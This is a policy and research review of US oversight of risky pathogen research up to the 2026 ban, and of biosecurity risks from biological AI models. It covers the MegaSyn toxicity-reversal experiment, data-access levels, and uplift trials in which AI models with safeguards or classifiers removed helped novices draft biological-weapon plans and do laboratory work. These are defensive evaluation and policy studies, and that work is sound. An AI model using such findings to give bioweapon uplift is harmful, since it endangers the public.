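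The requirement that a pathogen be highly virulent looked odd after 2020, because Covid has a low fatality rate but is so contagious that it still devastated the world (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). Zimmer and Mueller report that the NSABB was proposing to extend review to pathogens that do not kill a large share of the people they infect. Lipsitch said that the first draft made "important advances" but left a lot out. In December, he and other experts called for a "policy reset" in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022).

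### The Boston University hybrid

In October 2022, a team at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus. To learn why the Omicron variant caused milder disease than earlier ones, they put Omicron's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, onto the original strain from 2020. In tests on mice engineered to be very susceptible, Omicron killed none, the hybrid killed 80% and the original strain killed all of them.

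The university denied that this was gain-of-function research, because the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain. But the hybrid was much deadlier than Omicron, so a critic could call the same experiment gain-of-function. P3CO's definition depended on whether someone had enhanced a pathogen, and the answer here depends on which parent the hybrid is compared with. One reason to use Omicron as the baseline is that by late 2022 the original strain had almost disappeared and most people had some immunity to it. The purpose of the experiment is a reason to use the original strain, since the scientists had asked how much of its severity would remain after the swap.

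The university and its funder also disagreed about whether anyone should have asked for a review. An official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that had supported the laboratory, said the team had not described this experiment in its grant applications or progress reports, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss whether P3CO applied. Boston University answered that it had paid for the experiment with its own money, that NIH grants had supported only the tools used for it, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work.

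So it was unsettled whether the money made this federal research and whether the virus counted as enhanced. The HHS board could have ruled on the virus, but it never had the chance beforehand because the researchers saw no reason to tell NIAID and NIAID did not know what to refer.

### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that merged oversight of dual-use research of concern with the review of potential pandemic pathogens. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) reports that the policy would increase the number of studies needing special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Category 1 covered dual-use work on a much longer list of agents than the 15 listed in 2012. Category 2 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health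 explained that this term replaced "gain of function" because the older phrase was somewhat vague.

The policy would apply the highest level of scrutiny to research on extinct pathogens, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

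Responsibility for the first judgment moved toward the laboratory when NIH, in its instructions for carrying out the policy, told researchers to assess whether their own work belonged in either category. Their institutions needed a review committee and a contact person for dual-use research. Making researchers consider the question before starting might have prevented a repeat of the Boston University dispute, at least where federal money was clearly involved.

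The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement.

### Forty projects on hold

The order directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) reproduces the definition, which covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to useful drugs. NIH gave grantees less than two weeks to check their own projects and accepted no requests for exceptions.

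Experts disagreed about the order from the start. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported it, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop research with little risk and large potential benefits.

NIH then had to decide which projects the wording covered. Staff at NIAID listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH said that the staff had made their assessment "inappropriately", since the final decision on each project would be made under the forthcoming policy.

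Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 suspended. NIH had flagged 12 of them under the clause on drug resistance. The group says most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. In a letter from 40 organizations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) objected that the halted experiments included methods that tuberculosis researchers had used safely for more than 40 years.

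Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it. A laboratory strain is therefore unlikely to start a sudden epidemic, and most of these suspensions look like false positives. NIH could reply that it meant only to sort the projects roughly and examine them later. In principle that is a sensible way to avoid missing a dangerous project, but it holds up safe research when flagged work has to stop and nobody is available to examine it. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which meant early September 2025. The policy came more than ten months late.

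### What the 2026 policy prohibits

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. It replaces the policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It applies to any biological agent that can harm a living organism, food, materials or the environment, though it largely exempts purely computational research. The seven outcomes it lists are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, including drug resistance, greater transmissibility and a change in the species an agent infects. Making an agent more harmful now expressly includes creating "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Restoring an extinct agent now counts even if the agent was never on the 2012 list.

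A project falls under the ban if it both "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes and could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The executive order had covered only research that sought or achieved an outcome. The new wording also covers a project whose scientists hope to avoid a dangerous result but run a substantial risk of producing one.

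The text's examples of a significant consequence include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The 2011 ferret studies would almost certainly meet both parts of the test. A typical tuberculosis resistance study meets the first but seems unlikely to meet the second. It is less clear whether adapting a coronavirus to mice would meet both. The work changes the species the virus infects, and a footnote allows reviewers to weigh the value of new treatments against the possible harm but gives no method for doing so.

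Federal money cannot go to research that meets the definition. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes and have such consequences, can still receive funding after an outside review. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome when experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but "substantial risk" is not defined. Suppose experts think there is a 15% chance that an altered virus will spread more easily. That chance is certainly not trivial, but whether it is also substantial determines whether the project is illegal to fund or goes to the board.

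The board is a single review body for the whole federal government. It is supposed to finish each review within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for expedited cases involving national security or a declared emergency. It receives a full assessment of risks and benefits, but unlike the P3CO board, its task is to make sure that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy has no equivalent of the P3CO criterion about safer ways to answer the same question, although the board will write its own criteria.

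The paperwork also contradicts itself. A project in the "potential" category needs a risk mitigation plan before it can receive money, so approving the plan would allow the research to go ahead. But the definitions section says that such a plan is "not a plan on how to allow for" potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

The lead researcher on every proposal for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the work meets either definition. The university or company must confirm that statement, and the funding agency must look for projects that the researcher and institution both missed. If the answer is yes, a risk assessment follows with an institutional committee of at least five experts.

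Each year the board may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative attestations, so it could comply with the policy while auditing very few. Even at the full 25%, a laboratory that wrongly answered "no" once a year for three years would have a 42% chance of never being audited (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Auditing at that rate would also be a large workload. If agencies considered 10,000 proposals with negative attestations in a year, the board would have to check 2,500 of them.

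Researchers must immediately halt any project that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply to a scientist who fails to "recognize and report" a result that nobody anticipated, as well as to one who lies. Contracts and grants will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses.

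Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report relevant privately funded work once a year, so the government would now learn of a case like Boston University's even if the university had paid for everything. The policy only encourages equivalent oversight at institutions without federal money, and it still would not cover the Canadian team that synthesized horsepox.

### What has happened since July

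Reports of the deadlines differ because the policy counts them from its "issuance", which some commentators take to mean the date on the document and others the date of its release.

| Task | Time allowed | Counted from July 20 | Counted from July 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the review body | 90 days | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance and the list of foreign entities of concern | 120 days | November 17, 2026 | November 25, 2026 |
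| Institutions set up committees and name contacts | 180 days | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* puts implementation in mid-November, which fits the earlier date. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release instead. The policy is also inconsistent about how long agencies have for their guidance, giving 180 days in its opening section and 120 days later in the text. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days.

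The deadlines for the board and the guidance had passed by early December 2026 on either count. NIH does not appear to have announced meeting them. As of September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as on hold until the agency issued its own requirements. According to its July notice, the suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH published a draft biosafety policy in August, but it covers the general safety of work with biohazards and does not put the ban into effect.

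虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, reports that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others involve antibodies against deadly viruses but do not use the viruses themselves. By September 2026 the projects had been waiting for more than a year, although the board is supposed to review each one within 90 days.

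### Too loose, too strict or both

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes his argument that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue" and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable. He also wrote that funding agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

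Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford and has wanted stricter controls for over a decade, was unsure what the government had adopted. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". That seems right, because the ban's scope depends heavily on the phrase "substantial risk". An agency could read it so narrowly that the ban covers almost nothing or so broadly that it covers ordinary work on drug resistance, and neither reading would clearly violate the text.

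Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on" infectious disease research in general. She also pointed out that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will do, which is why they run it. This uncertainty is a serious problem because a scientist who wrongly answers "no" risks five years without federal funding, whereas one who wrongly answers "yes" faces months of extra review. Many will sensibly answer "yes" when in doubt. Some will move to a subject where the question never comes up, and the board would not see the experiments they chose not to propose.

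ASM said that shutting down the broadly defined categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely. Better laboratories would reduce the risk of escape but not the risk that someone misuses published results, which was the concern in 2011. ASM represents scientists whose funding is at stake, but that does not make the tuberculosis suspensions easier to defend.

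### Who should classify

Researchers have to make the first judgment, because they know the experiment best and are usually the first to see a surprising result. But the record gives little reason to leave the final decision to them. EcoHealth and Boston University each interpreted their duty to inform the funder more narrowly than the funder did. Both could have done so in good faith, since someone who has planned an experiment for months will naturally see reasons to think it is safe, and the definitions were vague enough to allow that judgment.

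Funders have more distance from the research, but their judgments have depended on who was in charge. During the 2014 pause, NIH released nearly half of the affected projects. Under P3CO, its institutes sent almost no projects to the HHS board. In 2025, NIH specialists and NIH leadership reached opposite conclusions about the same tuberculosis studies. The specialists understood the science better, but they worked for the institute that had funded the studies, so their opinion could not reassure anyone who already distrusted the agency.

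A truly independent board would avoid that conflict of interest, but the P3CO board belonged to NIH's parent department. Federal funding agencies will set up the new board, its members will include officials, and its recommendations will not bind the agencies. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that Senator Rand Paul has gone further, repeatedly proposing bills that would have a separate agency review risky projects before any federal department funds them.

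The P3CO board's few reviews were secret, and no decisions from the new board are public yet, so the case for an outside board rests mostly on the failures of the alternatives. The new board's independence will matter little if it sees only the projects that researchers and funders choose to send, so the random audits may be more important than the formal reviews. The board must publish its recommendations each year and name its members, which HHS did not do under P3CO. If it gives reasons for its recommendations, outsiders can compare its idea of a "substantial risk" with their own.

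## Applying the biosecurity categories to biological AI models

In 2020, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina drug-discovery company, to explain how someone might misuse AI that searches for medicines. The company had never considered the question. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, tested how their own software could be misused.

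The software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them using models that predict what each would do in the body. A molecule normally gains points for acting on a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. The team reversed the second part. In simplified form:

normal score = predicted effect on the target − predicted toxicity

reversed score = predicted effect on the target + predicted toxicity

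In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins reproduces the team's 2022 account. In less than six hours, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before", according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

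MegaSyn had no defect. It had to identify toxic molecules in order to avoid them, so the company could not have removed that ability without making the software worse at finding safe medicines. Nobody got past a safeguard either, since the people who reversed the scoring owned the software. A developer could still limit who may change the scoring. Ekins suggested a waiting list for users and an online interface that controls how they use the model. But similar open-source software was already available, so restricting MegaSyn alone would have achieved little.

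The experiment did not show that anyone could make a weapon this way. The team stopped before narrowing down the list by computer, and did not try to obtain the ingredients or make or test any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, not that the molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told *Scientific American* that past weapons programs had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice.

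Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, argued that the marginal uplift was close to zero. Specialists already knew that they could reverse the scoring, and the tools had long existed. The models could not reliably predict whether a molecule would be affordable to manufacture, and a weapon needs other properties besides toxicity. He allowed that a few kinds of new agent would interest an attacker, but thought the models available at the time did not help to find them. This is convincing for nerve agents, at least, because a group able to manufacture a new one could probably manufacture an old one, and the old ones are lethal enough.

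The US policies on dual-use research would not have required a review of the MegaSyn experiment, because they covered pathogens and biological toxins, while MegaSyn designed synthetic chemicals. The only checks came at publication. The Swiss laboratory that organized the conference approved the paper before the team submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details after the team had removed some. Ekins has since called for researchers to weigh the benefits and risks of such work before they start, and to ask whether they should do it at all.

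### From experiments of concern to capabilities of concern

Chemists have begun to borrow vocabulary from biology. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* adapts "dual use research of concern" into "dual use risks of predictive chemistry". Researchers in biology have adapted the categories themselves.

Biological AI models learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and similar data, while chatbots learn mainly from text. A scientist might use a biological model to predict which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies, a task that used to require long laboratory work. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues matched each category of dangerous experiment in the 2024 US policy with examples of what an AI model might do, which they called "capabilities of concern". One is the ability to predict or generate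 more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen.

They chose not to use a list of pathogens because it would have had the same blind spots as the 2012 list of agents and could make people less watchful for new dangers. They would keep lists for controlling access to the organisms, where the exact microbe matters.

They also put pandemics first, because testing a model for every possible biological harm would take too much effort. Unlike a toxin, which harms the people exposed to it, a transmissible virus can keep spreading. By this standard, even a biological version of MegaSyn that designed toxins would be a lower priority than a model that could make a mild flu virus more contagious.

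Their third criterion is that developers should test for these capabilities before release and decide beforehand which results would be unacceptable and how they would respond. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer committing to offer a model only through a platform that controls access if tests show that the model can predict viable variants of viruses it never saw in training.

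When Pannu and colleagues wrote, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the listed capabilities, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Others were under development.

Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Most of the models pose no substantial risk, so the lack of a safeguard is not a fault in them. If one of the few dangerous models helped someone do harm, there would usually be no safeguard that had failed, and the question would be whether the developer should have released the model without one.

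Many developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how the models behave. They cannot take the weights back, and users can remove any built-in safeguards. Hanke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to examine a risky model before anyone trains it, as a biosafety committee examines an experiment. The reviewers would also ask whether another approach could bring comparable benefits without the dangerous capability. This applies Lipsitch's argument about flu experiments to AI models.

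### Restricting the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a capability by leaving out the data a model would learn it from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with stricter access rules at each higher level. The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

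| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; this is the vast majority of biological data and stays unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence and resistance to immunity or medicines, in virus families likely to infect people |
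| BDL-4 | What makes some variants more transmissible, virulent or evasive than natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

The best evidence that withholding data works comes from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's colleagues later trained it further on sequences from viruses that infect people. It then made better predictions about human viruses it had not seen, and about which variants of the Covid virus escape immunity.

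This second result confirms that the data matter, but it also shows that leaving them out is an incomplete safeguard, because someone with the model's weights and a public database can undo some of the omission. The proposal therefore concentrates on newly created data, which nobody has yet posted online.

For the highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues favor "trusted research environments". An approved scientist sends a program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results leave it. Medical researchers in England already study patient records this way. This arrangement resembles the selective access that the NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers in 2011 and that officials later called unfeasible. It may be more practical here, because a scientist can train a model on data without taking a copy but has to read a paper's methods section to use it.

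The levels assume, perhaps wrongly, that data on what viruses do, such as how tightly a protein binds to human cells, is more dangerous than genetic sequences alone. Some models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. If larger models can do this well for many viruses, they could learn much of what the higher levels are meant to protect from the sequences in BDL-1. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the scheme. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, since sharing it quickly then helps public health.

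Hanke and colleagues would use the levels to decide which models need review before training. A model would qualify if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they planned to train it on any data above BDL-0. The data test is easier to apply, since developers know what data they intend to use but can only estimate what the model will be able to do. But like the 2012 list of agents, such a clear test will also cover some harmless projects.

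### Screening preprints with the same categories

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could apply these categories to the scientific literature, using bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for policy terms and the names of dangerous agents and laboratory techniques. The search matched 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

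They gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, which scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from the DURC categories, three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and the team devised the other five to detect sensitive technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

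The model flagged 232 papers (23%), 114 of them on at least one DURC criterion. The 23% rate applies only to papers the keyword search had already selected. If the model had flagged the other 1,361 at the same rate, the total would have been about 548, or roughly 1% of the original collection.

To check for errors, the team also scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 500 random papers from arXiv, which hosts mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. The bioRxiv papers averaged 0.020 and the arXiv papers 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the papers that contained the keywords. The method can therefore distinguish virology from unrelated work, but these checks did not test whether it can distinguish dangerous virology from safe virology, which is much harder. A second language model gave the keyword papers an average of only 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's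 1.162.

The team measured how well GPT-4.1's three runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached 0.80, the standard for reliable ones. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the model was consistent, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale check by human experts. They also label the fourth DURC criterion inconsistently, as "altered host range" in their definitions and "enhanced transmissibility" in their table of agreement.

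The instructions they gave the model also broadened the categories. The worked example is a study comparing how H5N1 strains from a human, a cow and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The sample answer gives it 4 out of 5 for "altered host range", although comparing existing strains does not alter any of them. Under the government's definitions, a reviewer would have asked whether the experiment was likely to change the virus. A program following this example instead picks out papers that discuss the same subject as a dangerous experiment.

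Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous. They suggest, among other things, using such screening to choose which papers to leave out when training scientific language models. With this many doubtful flags, a developer who did so could exclude a good deal of ordinary public health research from the training data of a model meant to help with that research.

### The computational clause in the 2026 policy

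Screening of this kind assumes that information can be dangerous before anyone uses it in a laboratory. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy banning federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research mostly sets its limit at a later stage. It does not prohibit "purely computational" work, including developing a model or using one to "design novel forms of biological agents". The ban and the review requirements apply once a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify such an agent.

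The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, a toxin, infectious material or a component of these, so a genetic sequence stored in a file does not qualify. Officials appear to think the danger they need to control begins when somebody plans to turn a design into biological material.

The one exception is computational work involving a foreign "entity of concern". The policy bars federal money for any life-science research with such partners abroad, so the exception is weak evidence about the dangers of computing.

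If the 2011 ferret studies were repeated under the policy, a team that looked for mutations by breeding the virus in ferrets would almost certainly lose its federal funding, while a team that used a model to predict the same mutations could keep it. There are good reasons to treat them differently, since a prediction may be wrong and cannot escape from a laboratory. Vaccine designers also need to predict how viruses will change, and a ban on such models would stop their work too.

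Yet the policy also counts an "information hazard" among the harmful consequences that can put an experiment under the ban. If a list of mutations from a ferret study is hazardous, an accurate list from a computer should be too.

The clause works best when the same people design an agent and make it, as the ferret teams did, because their planned laboratory work brings them under the policy. Once a model is published, different people can do the two steps. An American university could build the model with federal money, and someone abroad could use it in a private laboratory that the policy does not reach. Control over the physical step then depends on other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, signed an open letter asking Congress to require this screening, which would cover customers regardless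 of who funds them.

The 2024 policy had gone a little further. Hanke and colleagues note that it recommended that institutions voluntarily review computational models that directly enable the design of a dangerous new agent. The 2026 policy replaced this with a government group to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet, but gave the group no power to review models. In Britain, the *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, lists "unrestricted access to predictive, computational and synthesis technologies" among its examples of risk. That wording treats wide access to a model as part of the danger, whether or not its developer plans an experiment.

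### Can a category for experiments fit a general model?

DURC reviewers ask what a project can reasonably be expected to yield. That question suits an experiment, which has a stated aim and a planned end. A general model trained on genomes from a wide range of organisms has many possible uses, most of which its developers will never hear about. Other people can retrain it or connect it to other tools years after release, so reviewers have no final result to judge. Hanke and colleagues, who support reviewing AI models, call the existing laboratory frameworks "inappropriate" for them.

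The objection is weaker for models with a narrow purpose. Scientists built EVEScape, for example, to predict which viral mutations evade immunity. Its developers could have said before they began whether success would give the model a capability of concern, about as easily as Fouchier could have said what his ferret experiment was for.

For general models, Pannu and colleagues propose that developers test each capability separately. The developers' aims then matter much less, because a tester can measure how well a model predicts immune escape, for example, without knowing why anyone built it. If most models do badly on every test, that is a reason not to restrict them.

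The tests are hard to design. A genome model has to be tested on computational tasks rather than the written questions a chatbot can answer, and the biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2 used an existing scientific benchmark. Confirming that a designed virus works would require making it, which is the kind of experiment the rules exist to prevent. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests that measure the same skill on something harmless.

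A test result also applies only to the version of the model tested. Evo 2 would have looked fairly safe on human viruses before its further training and less so afterward. Hanke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to consider how easily others could modify a model, and whether it would exceed what existing open models can do. The second point concerns marginal uplift, which a capability test score alone cannot establish. The gap between test scores and uplift is even wider for chatbots, because a model may answer every question about a laboratory technique correctly and still leave a beginner unable to carry it out.

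## Trials of what AI models add to a novice's ability in biology

To measure how much a model adds to a person's ability, researchers give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. This is called an uplift trial, and its design comes from medicine:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices with little or no laboratory experience.
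2. They assign each person at random to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. If people chose for themselves, the keener ones might pick the model, and their keenness would look like uplift.
3. Both groups attempt the same task, which is either a written exercise or a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work.
4. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

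The control group works without the model, and its results are the baseline for measuring marginal uplift. When the groups are small, chance can make either one do better, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In one, the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The other study, by OpenAI, also tested work on paper, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

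### Written plans and computer tasks

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

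| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Claude Opus 4 seems to have helped people write better plans, but every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that counted as a critical failure.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), of Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, tested 57 novices on a wider range of computer-based tasks. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI access and internet only. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, with or without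 AI, and the longest tasks had a 13-hour limit. People with AI access could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

The team's headline is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and not the share of right answers. The control group was right about 5% of the time, so:

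odds without AI = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

odds with AI = 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219

accuracy with AI = 0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%

The team's own estimate is "over 17%", so accuracy rose about three and a half times. That is still a large gain, although novices with AI got most questions wrong.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for expert virologists. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so their score may understate their ability.

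AI access made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long virology design task. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The organizers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and the team suspects that this removed most of what a model could have added. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, which makes this result less reliable than the others.)

### Work at the bench

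*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The work took three days, and each person could try it twice. Five people had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

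| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because only four people finished on the first attempt. If ChatGPT had made no difference, there would have been a 26% chance that three or more of the four were in the ChatGPT group. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the task easier for the control group than it would have been for someone working alone.

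Watching people work was more informative than the counts. In an early version of the experiment, volunteers used ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have.

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After everyone had received four hours of training in using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants then worked alone in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

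The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available to them partway through the trial. The organizers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

The tasks imitated reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure an amount of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

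The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. They found no significant difference in this outcome.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
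| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| **All three central tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9)** |

The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

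### How much uplift the null result leaves open

It would be easy to report this trial as showing that AI gives novices no help in making a virus, but the counts are too small for that. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished the central tasks:

observed uplift = 4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

With so few successes, each group's true rate could be quite different from the observed one. A standard formula (Wilson's) gives a range of 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI group and 2.8% to 14.5% for the control group. The highest uplift that still fits the data combines the room above the AI group's rate with the room below the control group's:

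highest uplift = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = −1.4 + 8.3 = 6.9 points

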